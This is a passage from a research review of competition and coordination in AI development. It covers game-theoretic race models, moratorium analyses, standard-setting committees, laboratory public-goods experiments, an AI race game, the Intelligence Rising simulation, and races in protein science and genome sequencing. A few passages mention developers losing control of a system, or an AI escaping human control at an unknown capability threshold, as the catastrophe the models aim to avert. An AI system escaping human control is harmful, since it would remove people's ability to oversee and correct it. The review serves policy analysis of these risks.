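Each team draws a random capability between 0 and *µ*, then chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds the AI. The winner's project succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise ends in disaster for everyone. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is its enmity towards the other teams. When *e* = 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

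Armstrong and his co-authors looked for the safety levels at which no team could gain by changing its own. The analysis is easiest to follow when no team knows any team's capability, including its own. With *n* teams, each has a 1/*n* chance of winning. If one team cuts its safety by a small amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*µ*, and winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e* to it. But if it would have won anyway, the cut raises the chance of disaster by *ε*. The expected gain and loss balance when *s* = *µ*/(*en*). If that figure is above 1, the teams choose complete safety.

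The formulas for the three information cases give these chances of disaster at full enmity, with *µ* set at 2:

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

Extra teams make the race more dangerous in every row, mainly because each team has less chance of winning and so loses less by being careless. But they can make it safer when teams know only their own capability and capability matters much more than cutting corners, because only weak teams then take risks, and a weak team seldom beats four others. With *µ* at 5 and enmity at one half, the chance of disaster is 3 per cent with two teams and 1.3 per cent with five.

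More surprisingly, the teams are safest when they know least. If everyone's capability is public, the leader can maintain a safety level equal to its lead divided by *e*. At that level, the runner-up would have to take so much risk to overtake that it does just as well by letting the leader win. A leader that is 0.3 ahead of a bitter enemy therefore chooses a safety level of 0.3 and runs a 70 per cent risk of disaster. Amodei's argument that a lead makes caution possible works in the same way, but in the model a small lead allows very little caution.

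Openness is sometimes safer than secrecy. With two teams, *µ* at 1 and enmity at one half, the risk is 56 per cent when each team knows only its own capability and 42 per cent when both capabilities are public. Lower enmity reduces the risk in all three cases. Armstrong and colleagues suggest lowering enmity by sharing discoveries, merging projects or agreeing on common aims.

"Racing to the Precipice" (2013) judged AI research to be close to the case of complete ignorance, since nobody knew how hard the problem was or which route would work. Companies now compare their models on public tests every few weeks, which puts them much nearer to the case where every team knows how capable the others are.

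### What rivals know about each other

In that model, the highest score always wins. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) keeps the same payoffs for two states but lets the weaker one win sometimes. It calls the strength of the link between performance and victory "decisiveness", *m*. A state's chance of winning is 1/(1 + exp(−*m* × lead)). A state with a lead of 0.2 wins 55 per cent of the time when *m* is 1 and 88 per cent when *m* is 10.

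More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because giving up a little safety greatly improves the chance of winning. Decisiveness also determines whether openness helps. When states learn each other's capabilities, those that discover they are far apart compete less, but those that discover they are nearly level abandon precautions to get ahead. If luck decides most of the race, abandoning precautions achieves little, so the first effect is stronger. In a simulation with enmity at 0.9, public information was safer than private information until *m* reached about 6, and more dangerous above that.

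Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate this with historical cases. In 1957 the US Air Force privately believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, and the United States rushed to build its own. By 1961 the United States had 40 and the Soviet Union had 4. The researchers argue that Washington might not have raced if Moscow had been able to prove the lead it claimed. The launch of Sputnik, by contrast, revealed a close contest and made Eisenhower speed up a delayed satellite programme. South Africa hid its nuclear weapons, and no rival raced to match them.

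They chose these cases to illustrate the model, but the missile race only partly fits it. American officials knew by 1961 that they were well ahead, yet the United States had more than 1,000 missiles by 1965. Knowing about their large lead evidently did not calm the race. Their account of the atomic bomb is more persuasive. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium needed ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists in several countries were still publishing their results. By 1942 the estimates had narrowed, and the United States began to spend heavily and accept more risk. But it had also entered the war by then, so greater certainty about the technology was not the only change.

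Emery-Xu and colleagues extend the model in a way that bears on the fear that people relax when they share responsibility for a problem. In the basic version, only the winner's precautions affect the outcome, but in the extension the loser's do too, as they would if both states ran dangerous tests during the race. Each state then takes fewer precautions, because part of its safety work may protect its enemy's success.

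The size of this effect depends on enmity. When states don't know their capabilities and both projects matter equally, full enmity halves the safety level that each would otherwise choose, and an enmity of one half cuts it by a quarter. In this model, shared responsibility weakens effort most between the most hostile states, which is a reason to reduce hostility before relying on joint safety work.

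The model gives no reason to reject inspections, because it does not include agreements. Emery-Xu and colleagues point out that information can help rivals when each can base its conduct on what it sees the other do. The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman have modelled another drawback of openness, which is that monitoring can expose a state's weaknesses to its enemy.

### When a moratorium serves a state's own interest

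Armstrong and his co-authors assume that a disaster is never worse than a hated rival's victory. Roussel and colleagues drop that assumption in their May 2026 model of a moratorium on superintelligence, and this makes restraint much easier to explain.

Two states each choose to race or pause. A state that races gains speed, but its victory carries a 15 per cent chance of catastrophe, a figure based on surveys of AI researchers. A state that pauses takes full precautions, so its victory is safe. A safe victory is worth 1, a safe defeat 1 − *W* and a catastrophe −*C*. *W* measures the winner's advantage, so a defeated state gets nothing when *W* is 1. The chance of winning depends on the gap in capability and on *σ*, the uncertainty about whether and how anyone can build superintelligence.

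For evenly matched rivals, the formulas in their appendix give these thresholds for *C*:

| Conditions | Both race if *C* is below | Both pause, whatever they expect of each other, if *C* is above |
|---|---|---|
| Winner takes all, low uncertainty (*W* = 1, *σ* = 0.1) | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| Winner takes all, more uncertainty (*W* = 1, *σ* = 0.2) | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| Loser gets some benefit, low uncertainty (*W* = 0.7, *σ* = 0.1) | 0.8 | 5.9 |

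Between the two thresholds the states are in a stag hunt, and each will pause only if it thinks the other is likely enough to do so. In the top row, a *C* of 1.6 means that the gap between defeat and catastrophe is 1.6 times the gap between victory and defeat. A government that expects an accident it could recover from may well have a *C* below 1.6. One that takes human extinction seriously will probably have a *C* above 8.9, and would then pause without needing to trust the other state.

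When rivals are unequal, the leader is more willing to pause than the laggard. If one state is far enough ahead to win 88 per cent of the time when both make the same choice, it will pause once *C* is above about 1.4, even if the other races. The laggard will pause only once *C* is above about 3.6. Between those values the leader pauses and the laggard races, which raises the laggard's chance of winning from 12 to 38 per cent. Roussel and colleagues call this situation Subversion. It supports the claim that a lead allows a country to slow down, but it also shows that the laggard may use the pause to narrow the gap.

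Other modellers have looked for ways to keep the laggard out of the race. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) describes a pact in which the laggard gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. The pact needs no outside enforcer, but when the rewards for dominance are high, it works only if the gap between the two sides is in a middle range. *Safety Not Guaranteed* models states that may deploy a technology before they have learned to make it safe. In this model, a laggard that is only moderately hostile, or not very capable, waits without being offered anything in return, unless it catches up with the leader.

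The moratorium model's assumptions favour pausing. In the model, a pause removes all danger, has no drawback except slower development, and still ends with somebody safely building superintelligence. This is closer to slow, careful development than to a ban. If careful development still carried some risk, or if a long delay lost years of medical and economic benefits, *C* would have to be higher before states chose to pause.

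Roussel and colleagues accept that there is little room for a moratorium, but they think it is growing because people see the danger as more serious. They cite open letters, opinion polls, the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park and the safety institutes that governments set up afterwards. These show that concern has spread, but they are weaker evidence of the value *C* has for the few officials who would decide whether to race.

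### Committees, markets and a mixture of the two

Rivals who agree that they need a common rule can still fight over whose rule to adopt. In *Coordination through Committees and Markets*, Farrell and Saloner (1988) studied this problem for compatibility standards, which let one company's products work with another's. Every firm gains from a common standard, but each prefers its own design.

Farrell and Saloner compared three procedures for reaching a common standard. In a committee, the firms negotiate before either makes an irrevocable choice. In a market, they don't talk, and they coordinate only if one firm commits itself and the other follows. The hybrid allows both negotiation and unilateral moves. They found that the committee is slower than the market but more likely to produce a common standard, and that it does better overall even when speed has value. The hybrid does better than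 the committee alone.

Farrell and Simcoe (2011) explain in *Four Paths to Compatibility* that the market in this model is a game of "grab the dollar" and the committee is a "war of attrition". In grab the dollar, each player wants to move first, but both lose out if they move together. In a war of attrition, each player holds out, hoping the other will give way.

This example, which is not Farrell and Saloner's own, shows how a market fails. If one firm jumps and the other waits and then follows, the first gets 3 and the second gets 2. Both get 1 if they jump at the same time with different designs, and 0 if both wait. Suppose each firm jumps with probability *q*. Jumping is then worth 3(1 − *q*) + *q* on average, and waiting is worth 2*q*. These are equal when *q* is 3/4. Two firms that behave alike therefore both jump with probability 9/16, and each gets 1.5 on average.

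Suppose the same firms meet in a committee instead. At each meeting, a firm can insist on its own design or give way, and if both give way they toss a coin. Each failed meeting lowers each firm's payoff by 0.1. Neither firm can gain by changing its behaviour when each gives way about 9.5 per cent of the time, so they need between five and six meetings on average. The delay lowers each firm's payoff by almost half a point, to about 2.05, but they never adopt incompatible designs.

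A firm stalls because waiting costs it little and the other might yield. If the other firm can leave the room and launch its own product, the firm that keeps insisting may find that it has to follow. The threat of a unilateral move therefore ends the stalling. Adding that option to the illustration gives the third row:

| Procedure | Average number of rounds | Chance of a collision | Average payoff |
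|---|---|---|---|
| Market, one round | 1 | 56% | 1.50 |
| Committee | 5.5 | 0% | 2.05 |
| Committee with unilateral moves | 1.3 | 30% | 2.03 |

With these payoffs, the time saved and the extra collisions almost cancel out. Farrell and Saloner's model favours the hybrid under its own assumptions, which other negotiations may not meet. *Standard Setting Committees* (Simcoe, 2008) did find stalling at the body that writes internet standards when commercial interests grew there.

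### Whether the mixture works for safety

A firm that launches an incompatible product can withdraw it, losing mainly money and customers' patience. A developer that releases a dangerous AI model's weights, or loses control of a system, may be unable to undo it. As a rough illustration of the effect, if the payoff for a collision in the earlier example changes from 1 to −10, the players become much more cautious about jumping. They take 3.3 rounds on average to settle, and about 2 per cent of their negotiations end in a collision. Farrell and Saloner likewise found that the hybrid behaves more like a committee as coordination becomes more important than the conflict over whose design wins.

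This caution is less reassuring when there is a 2 per cent chance of an irreversible catastrophe than it would be in a dispute about plugs, especially since most of the people who would suffer the catastrophe have no seat on the committee. The calculation also assumes that both players know how bad a collision would be. A developer that thinks the danger is exaggerated will keep jumping as if the payoff were still 1.

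The games differ more deeply in how the other side responds to a move. A firm that follows its rival's standard gains compatibility, which ends the dispute. In the shared-loss game, A's best reply to a racing B is to race as well. The threat to move would still end the stalling in a safety negotiation, but by starting the race that the negotiators were trying to prevent.

Unilateral restraint is more promising. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh 2026) models two firms that keep advancing a technology until each decides to stop for good. The risk of disaster depends on the more advanced firm's technology and ends when both have stopped. Once the danger is high enough compared with the profit from going further, each firm wants to stop if the other does. If each can see immediately that the other has stopped, neither goes beyond a definite limit. A firm can then lead by stopping first, knowing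 that its rival will follow.

Mutual restraint depends on each firm quickly detecting that the other has stopped. Until its rival notices, a firm that has stopped falls behind and is still exposed to the disaster that racing could cause. Fudenberg and Koh show that if detection is slow enough, both firms may race until disaster strikes, and neither can gain by stopping alone. With faster detection, both eventually stop, but each would prefer the other to stop first.

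Trust matters too, because a firm may suspect that its rival will never stop. In a version of the model where the danger is high from the start, low trust always leads to disaster. At intermediate trust, the firms may stop at once or race to the end. At high trust, an endless race between two rational firms becomes very unlikely. Better monitoring can do harm at intermediate trust, because a firm loses less by waiting for the other to stop first. If monitoring becomes faster still, stopping becomes worthwhile again.

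The hybrid result therefore applies to visible acts of restraint, which a rival has reason to copy, but not to irreversible deployment. A safety agreement could let any member adopt stricter precautions without the others' consent, but require that consent before anyone takes a step the others could not reverse. Members could still deadlock over the common rules. Farrell and Simcoe (2009) show that a neutral party with no special knowledge can improve on a war of attrition by stepping in to choose. A government could do this for its own companies, but rival states would have to agree on who would choose.

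### What the models leave out

Most of these models have two players, but Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, considers three AI companies that share the risk of catastrophe and compete for a commercial prize. When they race, they pass through the most dangerous period of development in 18 months. Under a common rule that served their joint interest, they would take 69 months, and the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 to about 4 per cent. If one company adopts the slower pace alone, the others slow down only partly. Adding companies makes each one race harder.

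The 18 months and the 75 per cent come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan set the strength of the competition to make the companies race at the assumed speed, so these figures are not forecasts. The result is still useful as a warning about two-player models, in which one restrained player makes up half of all the players.

The models also treat a country or company as a single decision-maker. Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that an American president may sacrifice the country's long-term interest to win elections. Choices in the shared-loss game depend on the *L* felt by the people who decide, and a leader who expects to leave office before any disaster may feel very little of it. Emery-Xu and colleagues come closest to including politics, by assuming that democracies mind disasters more than autocracies do. A democracy facing an autocracy then takes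 fewer precautions than it would against another democracy. But each country in their model is still a single player, with no parliament, army or press.

The people in these models also never get tired, frightened or complacent. Armstrong's teams are equally capable whether hurried or calm. In the moratorium model, a pause delivers complete safety without anyone having to do the work. Gan's safety researchers learn at the same monthly rate through 69 months of coordination as through 18 months of racing, so they accumulate nearly four times as much safety knowledge when coordinating. The extra months would be worth less if the researchers or their employers relaxed once the race ended.

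The shared-loss game can show how much this would matter. If an agreement makes both countries neglect their safety work, so that joint restraint is worth 4 − *k* instead of 4, holding back requires *p* ≥ 2/(1 + *L* − *k*). When *L* is 3, a *k* of 1 raises the necessary confidence from 50 to 67 per cent, and a *k* above 2 makes racing the better choice however much the countries trust each other. When *L* is 7, a *k* of 1 raises the necessary confidence only from 25 to 29 per cent.

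A modest loss of urgency would therefore undermine an agreement about a moderate danger but hardly affect one about a grave danger. Theorists cannot derive *k* from the payoffs, because it depends on how people behave under pressure and after the pressure lifts. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) found that a player's position in the race affected how safely that player behaved, which suggests that feelings about the contest may matter as well as its stakes.

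## Experiments and simulation games

Experimenters can watch how people respond to a shared danger or a rival's lead.

### A shared loss with an uncertain threshold

*On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2014) describes a game in which 500 students at the University of Magdeburg were asked to work together to avert a disaster. Barrett and Dannenberg had climate change in mind, but the game fits any danger that begins at some threshold.

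The students played in groups of ten. Each could buy ten poker chips for the group at €0.10 each and ten more at €1 each. Every chip bought earned each member €0.05. If the group's chips fell short of the threshold, each member lost €15. Before buying, players proposed a group target and pledged an individual contribution, but the pledges were not binding. After some practice rounds, each group played once for money.

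The threshold averaged 150 chips in every version. Some groups knew that it was exactly 150. Others knew only a range, from which a computerised wheel picked the threshold after everyone had bought their chips.

| Threshold | Groups that averted the loss, out of ten | Players who kept their pledges |
|---|---|---|
| 150 | 8 | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | 4 for certain; the other 6 had at least a 30% chance | 80% |
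| 140 to 160 | 0 | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | 0 | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | 0, though one group slightly reduced its risk | 18% |

Cooperation collapsed when the range widened from 10 chips to 20, as the theory predicted. A €1 chip cost its buyer €0.95, because the buyer got €0.05 back. With a range of 10, one more chip cut the risk of losing €15 by 10 percentage points, which was worth €1.50. With a range of 20, it cut the risk by only 5 points, worth €0.75, so a selfish player would stop paying. The game is a stag hunt below the break-even range of 15.8 chips and a prisoner's dilemma above it. Yet even at the widest range, ten players who bought every chip would have finished with €30 each, compared with €16 if nobody had bought any.

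AI developers are in a similar position if a system could escape human control at some unknown level of capability. Each further step adds only a little risk, so each developer has a reason to take it, although all of them would prefer to stop in time. Talks could therefore fail even if everyone involved believed in the danger.

By the same arithmetic, players facing the widest range would have had reason to contribute fully if each had stood to lose €95 instead of €15. Governments that expect human extinction might therefore cooperate despite great uncertainty, as the moratorium models also predict. As in any stag hunt, each would still need some confidence that the others would cooperate.

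In earlier work, Barrett and Dannenberg found that uncertainty about the size of the loss did not change behaviour. Negotiators may therefore gain more from agreeing where a danger begins than from agreeing how bad it would be. If the threshold is too vague to deter anyone, Barrett and Dannenberg recommend penalties, citing the trade restrictions in the Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer. Governments could apply this to AI by agreeing on a precise line well short of the suspected danger and punishing whoever crossed it. *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* reports that groups cooperate more with even an uncertain threshold than with none.

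The failures in Magdeburg look more like free riding than complacency. In a questionnaire after the game, players who faced the wider ranges said they made their proposals and pledges mainly to get others to contribute. This fits the worry that each party to an agreement will leave the work to others. It also weakens the counterargument that the threat of the hazard will motivate everyone to contribute, since these players knew exactly what the hazard would cost them.

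### Teams that compete while their members cooperate

Barrett and Dannenberg studied groups that had no rivals. Other experimenters have tested bounded competition fairly directly, by adding rival groups and checking whether people do more for their own group when it competes under fixed rules.

Puurtinen and Mappes (2008), in *Between-group competition and human cooperation*, gave each of 192 Finnish students 20 units of money a round to keep or put into a project shared by four people. The experimenters doubled the money in the project and divided it equally, so each unit put in returned only half a unit to the contributor. In the competitive version, they then paired groups at random, and the group with less money paid the other twice the difference.

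Over ten rounds, students earned an average of 251 units without competition and 333 with it, out of a possible 400. Judging by these earnings, they contributed about a quarter of their money without competition and two-thirds with it. Contributions also held nearly steady from round to round with competition but fell without it.

Team spirit may explain part of this, since students in the competitive game saw their group more as collaborators and felt angrier at members who gave little. But the transfer between groups also meant that contributing no longer cost the individual anything. Every unit that a winning group gained from the transfer came from a losing one, so average earnings rose only because the contributions themselves were productive.

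Reuben and Tyran (2008), in *Everyone is a Winner*, tested a form of competition that every group could win. They had 150 students play in sets of five groups, first for ten periods without competition and then for ten with it. They ranked the groups by total contributions and cut the earnings of every group below first place. Tied groups shared a rank, so if all five contributed the same amount, they all came first and none lost earnings.

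The penalties could be severe. In one version, a student whose three partners gave everything could earn 44 points by giving nothing, against 32 by joining them. With competition, the same selfish choice could drop the group to last place and leave the student with 8.8 points. The three versions differed in how much a group lost by coming lower:

| Penalty | Average contribution out of 20, without and with competition | Average earnings, without and with competition | Students who earned more with competition |
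|---|---|---|---|
| 20% of earnings for each place below first | 6.3, 18.4 | 23.8, 24.5 | 70% |
| 50% for any place below first | 8.8, 17.4 | 24.4, 24.0 | 56% |
| 5% for each place below first | 10.0, 13.7 | 25.0, 24.7 | 49% |

Contributions nearly tripled under the harshest scheme, but average earnings did not change significantly under any scheme because the penalties offset the gains. Under the two harsher schemes, the best group's average earnings rose from 27.0 to 30.4 points while the worst group's fell from 21.8 to 14.2, which suggests that losers may do badly even in a contest that everyone can win.

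Competition always came second in these sessions, so practice or frustration with the first game may explain some of the increase. Puurtinen and Mappes reversed the order in half of their sessions and found that students contributed more to the competitive game when they played it second. Competition still raised contributions, and *Between-group competition, intra-group cooperation and relative performance* reports the same effect under several other sets of rules.

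A rival may not be necessary to raise cooperation, though. In a 2017 experiment, Jordan, Jordan and Rand found that a fixed target raised cooperation as much as competition between groups did. Majolo and Romero (2018), in *No unique effect of intergroup competition on cooperation*, object that competition in nature always sets a target, since an animal has to outdo its opponent, and that separating the two reveals little about evolution. They may be right about evolution, but a regulator can easily set a target without holding a contest. Böhm and Rockenbach (2013), in *The Inter-Group Comparison*, found that just showing groups how another group was doing raised cooperation and efficiency, without the losses a conflict causes.

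These results are encouraging for people who fear that cooperation reduces effort, but what the groups compete over matters. In these games, it is how much their members contribute to a common good. Ranking AI companies by the quality of their safety work would resemble Reuben and Tyran's contest, but the experiments give no reason to expect that a race to release the most capable model would improve safety. Competition can also produce too much effort. *Conditional cooperation in group contests* reports that when rival groups fight over a prize, people consistently put in more effort than the theory predicts.

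Getting rivals to accept a useful contest is a separate problem. In *Competition, Cooperation and Collective Choice*, Markussen, Reuben and Tyran let players vote on whether to introduce one. Majorities almost always voted in favour, but when the likely losers had a veto, they often used it, so the players gave up substantial gains. Sovereign states have a veto of this kind over any treaty.

### Playing an AI race

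In a more recent experiment, *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, 338 online participants played competing companies in pairs, choosing between safe and unsafe development in each round. Safe development moved a company forward one step, while unsafe development moved it one and a half steps and brought a higher immediate payment. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20 per cent chance of ending after each one. The company in front at the end won 100 points, which the two split if they tied.

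Depending on the version, a winner who had always made unsafe choices had a 10, 60 or 90 per cent chance of losing all the points earned in the race. A winner who had made unsafe choices half the time faced half that risk. In a race of average length, two players who were always safe could expect 59 points each. Two who were always unsafe could expect about 61 points each at the lowest risk level, 27 at the middle one and 7 at the highest.

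People often chose unsafe development even at the highest level. The researchers had predicted that players would be safer at 90 per cent than at 60, and that those more willing to gamble would be less safe, but neither prediction held. They then looked for other patterns and found that players tended to copy each other. When the two players were tied and one had been safe, that player's odds of choosing unsafely were nearly twice as high after the rival made an unsafe move as after a safe one. This is at least consistent with the models in which seeing a rival's restraint encourages a player to show restraint too.

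The evidence for the effect in the title is fragile. After both players had made safe moves, those further behind were more likely to make an unsafe one, but the result was barely significant in one analysis (*p* = 0.048) and not significant in another (*p* = 0.113). After a player's own unsafe move, the estimate had the opposite sign. Every participant also had a rival, so the experiment cannot show how much more safely people would have played without one. The danger fell only on the winner, whereas the main fear in the AI debate is a disaster that harms everyone, including the loser.

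Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, had seven language models play the same race, with up to five players. Initial comprehension tests showed that a model could recall the rules well but keep poor track of the race and miscalculate expected payoffs. Relabelling the answers or supplying correct arithmetic could change a model's later choices, even though the rules stayed the same. Models with similar overall rates of unsafe play also reacted differently to a rival's moves, and adding players had no uniform effect. Language models are cheap to use as players, but these results are a reason not to treat their choices as a forecast of what people would do.

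### Intelligence Rising

Some simulations give up experimental control to get closer to real politics. The best documented is Intelligence Rising, a role-playing game about the years before AI transforms society as deeply as farming or the steam engine did. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on 43 sessions of the game between September 2020 and July 2024.

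Usually 8 to 12 people play in four teams. Two teams represent the governments of the United States and China, and two represent technology companies. In each turn, which covers about two years, a team can take two policy actions it invents and divide its research effort among projects, openly or in secret. A facilitator decides the results, often with dice. If a team deploys transformative AI, another roll helps determine whether the AI is safe.

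In the simulation games, the companies nearly always raced when research was public. They spent a lot of time telling governments how important safety was while often neglecting it themselves. In almost every session, the facilitator explicitly offered the team about to deploy transformative AI the chance to delay for safety, and no team took it. In quite a few games, the side that was behind attacked the leader to stop the deployment.

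Good endings almost always required coordination, and pausing development earlier often prevented a catastrophe. But only a few games produced an agreement to slow down or build the technology jointly. In those games the facilitator asked each party in secret whether it would comply, and usually at least one defected. Gruetzemacher and colleagues also noticed that when governments took strong action on safety early, they sometimes shifted their attention to other goals in later turns. Critics of cooperation fear this kind of complacency, although here it could follow any strong policy, whether or not the players had agreed on it with a rival.

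This is weak evidence about how real governments would behave. The three facilitators helped design the game, decided the results of players' actions, and wrote the paper from their recollections. They filled in a record for only 17 of the 43 games. They had also compared notes for years, so their agreement adds little evidence. Many players already worked on AI or were training to, and some sessions took place at conferences where concern about AI risk was common.

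The rules also partly determine some of the findings. The designers made companies race ahead and cause problems unless governments acted early, so the game was almost certain to show slow governments struggling to keep up. Players also know that the session is about to end, and a team that holds back on the last turn has no later turn in which to benefit. Nobody ran a comparison in which similar players started from a cooperative default. The sessions are more useful for finding moves that planners may have overlooked, such as an attack by the losing side, than for estimating how likely those moves are.

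### From students to governments

The controlled experiments provide stronger evidence of cause and effect. When Barrett and Dannenberg widened a range by a few chips and cooperation collapsed, the players' culture or history could not easily explain the change. A government that relies on voluntary pledges in a similar situation should at least be able to explain why its case is different.

States could plausibly cooperate more or less than the students did. The students were anonymous and could not inspect or punish each other, so they may have broken promises more readily than states that must deal with each other for decades. They also believed what the experimenter told them about the size of the loss and the range of the threshold, whereas officials dispute both. Reuben and Tyran's players took home about $24 on average, and Barrett and Dannenberg gave theirs an extra €20 so that nobody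 could lose money overall. Much larger stakes might make people more careful, or more afraid of being exploited.

Short games are least informative about urgency. Students in these experiments contributed by entering a number on a screen, and giving 18 points took no more work than giving 6. They did not have to do research well, keep staff from leaving for a more exciting project or defend a budget every year. The games also ended the same day, so the students could not grow complacent over a decade of apparent safety.

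## How research races and alliances affect speed and quality

Unlike players in the laboratory games, structural biologists spend months or years on one problem, produce results that other people rely on, and risk a rival publishing first. They work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins, which drug designers use to look for molecules that will bind to them. In *Race to the Bottom*, Hill and Stein (2025) used the field's public archive to measure how competition changes the speed and quality of this work.

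### Races to solve proteins

Most of these scientists have used X-ray crystallography. They grow crystals of the protein, fire X-rays at them and adjust a model of the atoms until it fits the resulting pattern. Rushing can make the structure less accurate, because growing better crystals and refining the model for longer can both improve it.

Scientists deposit their structures in the Protein Data Bank, which calculates or checks several quality scores for each one, so nobody can flatter their own work. Hill and Stein combined three of the scores into an index:

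- Resolution is the fineness of detail in the X-ray data, in angstroms (ten-billionths of a metre). Below 1.5, scientists can distinguish individual atoms. Above 4, the positions of individual atoms are meaningless.
- R-free measures how badly the model fits about a tenth of the data, which the scientist set aside while building it. A perfect model scores 0, and a random arrangement of atoms scores about 0.63.
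- Ramachandran outliers are places where the protein's backbone bends at an unrealistic angle, usually because of an error in the model.

To estimate which proteins looked most valuable before anyone had solved them, they also predicted how often other researchers would cite each structure, using only facts known beforehand, such as the type of protein, the organism it came from and the number of earlier papers about it. They called this prediction the project's potential. It explained only about 18 per cent of the variation in citation rankings, but it identified the proteins that attracted rivals. To measure competition, they counted two teams as racing if the loser had already deposited its structure when the winner's became public.

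Proteins at the 10th percentile of potential had about a 6 per cent chance of being in a race, and those at the 90th percentile had a chance 3.8 percentage points higher. Scientists also completed the high-potential structures sooner, but at lower quality.

Hill and Stein tested whether high-potential structures were of poorer quality because the proteins were harder to work on. They adjusted for the size of the protein, and then compared projects led by the same scientist. They also looked at structural-genomics groups, publicly funded teams whose mission is to cover as many kinds of protein as possible. These groups published papers on only 19 per cent of their structures, compared with 83 per cent for other laboratories, so they had much less reason to fear coming second. If difficulty alone explained the poorer quality, it should have affected both kinds of team equally.

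The table gives the differences between high- and low-potential proteins that follow from their estimates. Quality is in standard deviations of the index.

| Comparison | Time saved on high-potential proteins | Quality lost |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary laboratories | 2.4 months | 0.67 |
| Adjusted for the protein's size | 2.3 months | 0.61 |
| Projects led by the same scientist | 1.5 months (not significant) | 0.49 |
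| Ordinary laboratories relative to structural-genomics groups | 4.3 months | 0.39 |

The last row gives the best estimate of the effect of competition. This estimate may be too low, because the structural-genomics groups also did somewhat worse on high-potential proteins and may have felt some competition themselves.

In a simple comparison, Hill and Stein found no detectable difference in quality between structures that had been in a race and those that had not, which seems to conflict with this account. They reply that scientists rush because they fear a rival, whether or not one exists, and that the archive contains evidence only of the races in which both teams got close to the end. This is plausible, and a survey experiment supports it. They asked 309 structural biologists to imagine a project. Those who were told they very likely had a rival expected to finish in 11 months, compared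 with 17 for those told that a rival was unlikely. The first group also planned slightly fewer checks, scoring 3.4 per cent lower on an index of six precautions. Researchers in other sciences answered similarly, although people may not behave as they say they would.

Competition does make people hurry, as critics of cooperation claim, but a team can also move quickly without a race if its job is to get results out. The structural-genomics groups, for example, took about 0.6 years on average between collecting their X-ray data and depositing a structure, while other laboratories took 1.7. This doesn't prove that they worked harder, because their proteins were simpler and they seldom stopped to write a paper.

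Later teams closed about three-quarters of the quality gap, but they usually had to grow new crystals and start again, and the first improvement took 3.1 years on average. Hill and Stein multiplied the number of repeated structures by the cost of solving one to estimate that researchers had spent between $1.5 billion and $8.8 billion on improvements since the archive opened in 1971.

The top of that range is hard to accept because it counts 54,816 repeats, more than half of which did not improve the measured quality. Counting only the repeats that improved it gives about $1.5 billion to $3.3 billion, and scientists would surely have done some of those anyway as their equipment improved. But neither range includes the cost of delays to drug development. Drug designers generally need a resolution of 2.5 angstroms or better, and about 35 per cent of the first structures from ordinary laboratories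 did not reach it.

*Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science* (2025), a companion study by the same two economists, measured what scientists lose by coming second. Scooped projects were nearly 20 per cent less likely to appear in a top journal and received 21 per cent fewer citations, according to Kellogg Insight (2025), a magazine of Northwestern University's business school. Scientists expected to lose 59 per cent of their citations, almost three times the actual loss. They were therefore rushing partly to avoid a penalty they overestimated, and better information about it might have slowed them down without any agreement between rivals.

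Structural biologists once limited their races through an informal agreement, with no inspector to enforce it. If one team announced that it had grown crystals of a protein, others usually left it alone to finish. Teams still competed to grow the crystals, an uncertain step where several attempts made success more likely, but not on the later work, where patience improved the result. The agreement broke down as the field grew and unsolved proteins became scarcer, and scientists now keep their projects secret.

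### The race for the human genome

The Human Genome Project, a publicly funded international consortium, began in 1990 and planned to read all three billion letters of human DNA by 2005. In May 1998 the biologist Craig Venter and his new company, later named Celera, said they would do it in three years. That September the public project moved its deadline up to 2003 and added a rough "working draft" for 2001. Six months later it moved the draft up to spring 2000. Both sides published drafts in February 2001, and the public project declared its sequence complete in April 2003.

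Observers disagreed about how much of the hurry was due to Celera. Smaglik's *Human Genome Project Deadline Moves Up Two Years, to 2003* (1998) presented the new draft as the public project's response to the company. The National Human Genome Research Institute, which led much of the American work, said in *Genome Project Leaders Announce Intent to Finish Sequencing the Human Genome* (1998) that the plan came out of a year and a half of consultation, which must have begun about a year before Venter's announcement. Progress Educational Trust's *human genome project ahead of schedule* reported that when the schedule moved up again in 1999, the project's leaders credited their pilot studies, while some researchers also credited the race.

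Public officials had an obvious reason not to credit a competitor, but the pilot studies had cut costs, to 20 to 30 cents a letter according to NHGRI's *Human Genome Project Announces Successful Completion of Pilot Project*. Celera seems most likely to have influenced the decision to publish a draft, because the project had previously aimed for a nearly perfect sequence and the draft's first deadline was close to Celera's. The case that Celera moved the final date is weaker.

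The cooperative project had also made progress before Celera arrived. Its plan for 1993 to 1998 called for 80 million letters of sequence, mostly from organisms other than humans, and NHGRI reported that public databases held more than three times that amount by September 1998. The project set its own target and could have chosen an easy one, but there is little sign here that it had slowed down because it lacked a competitor.

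The rush also did less lasting damage to quality than rushing did in structural biology. Scientists could close gaps and correct errors in the draft without discarding the rest, whereas a team with a poor protein structure usually needs new crystals. Hill and Stein make the general point that hasty work is much less wasteful when others can build on it directly.

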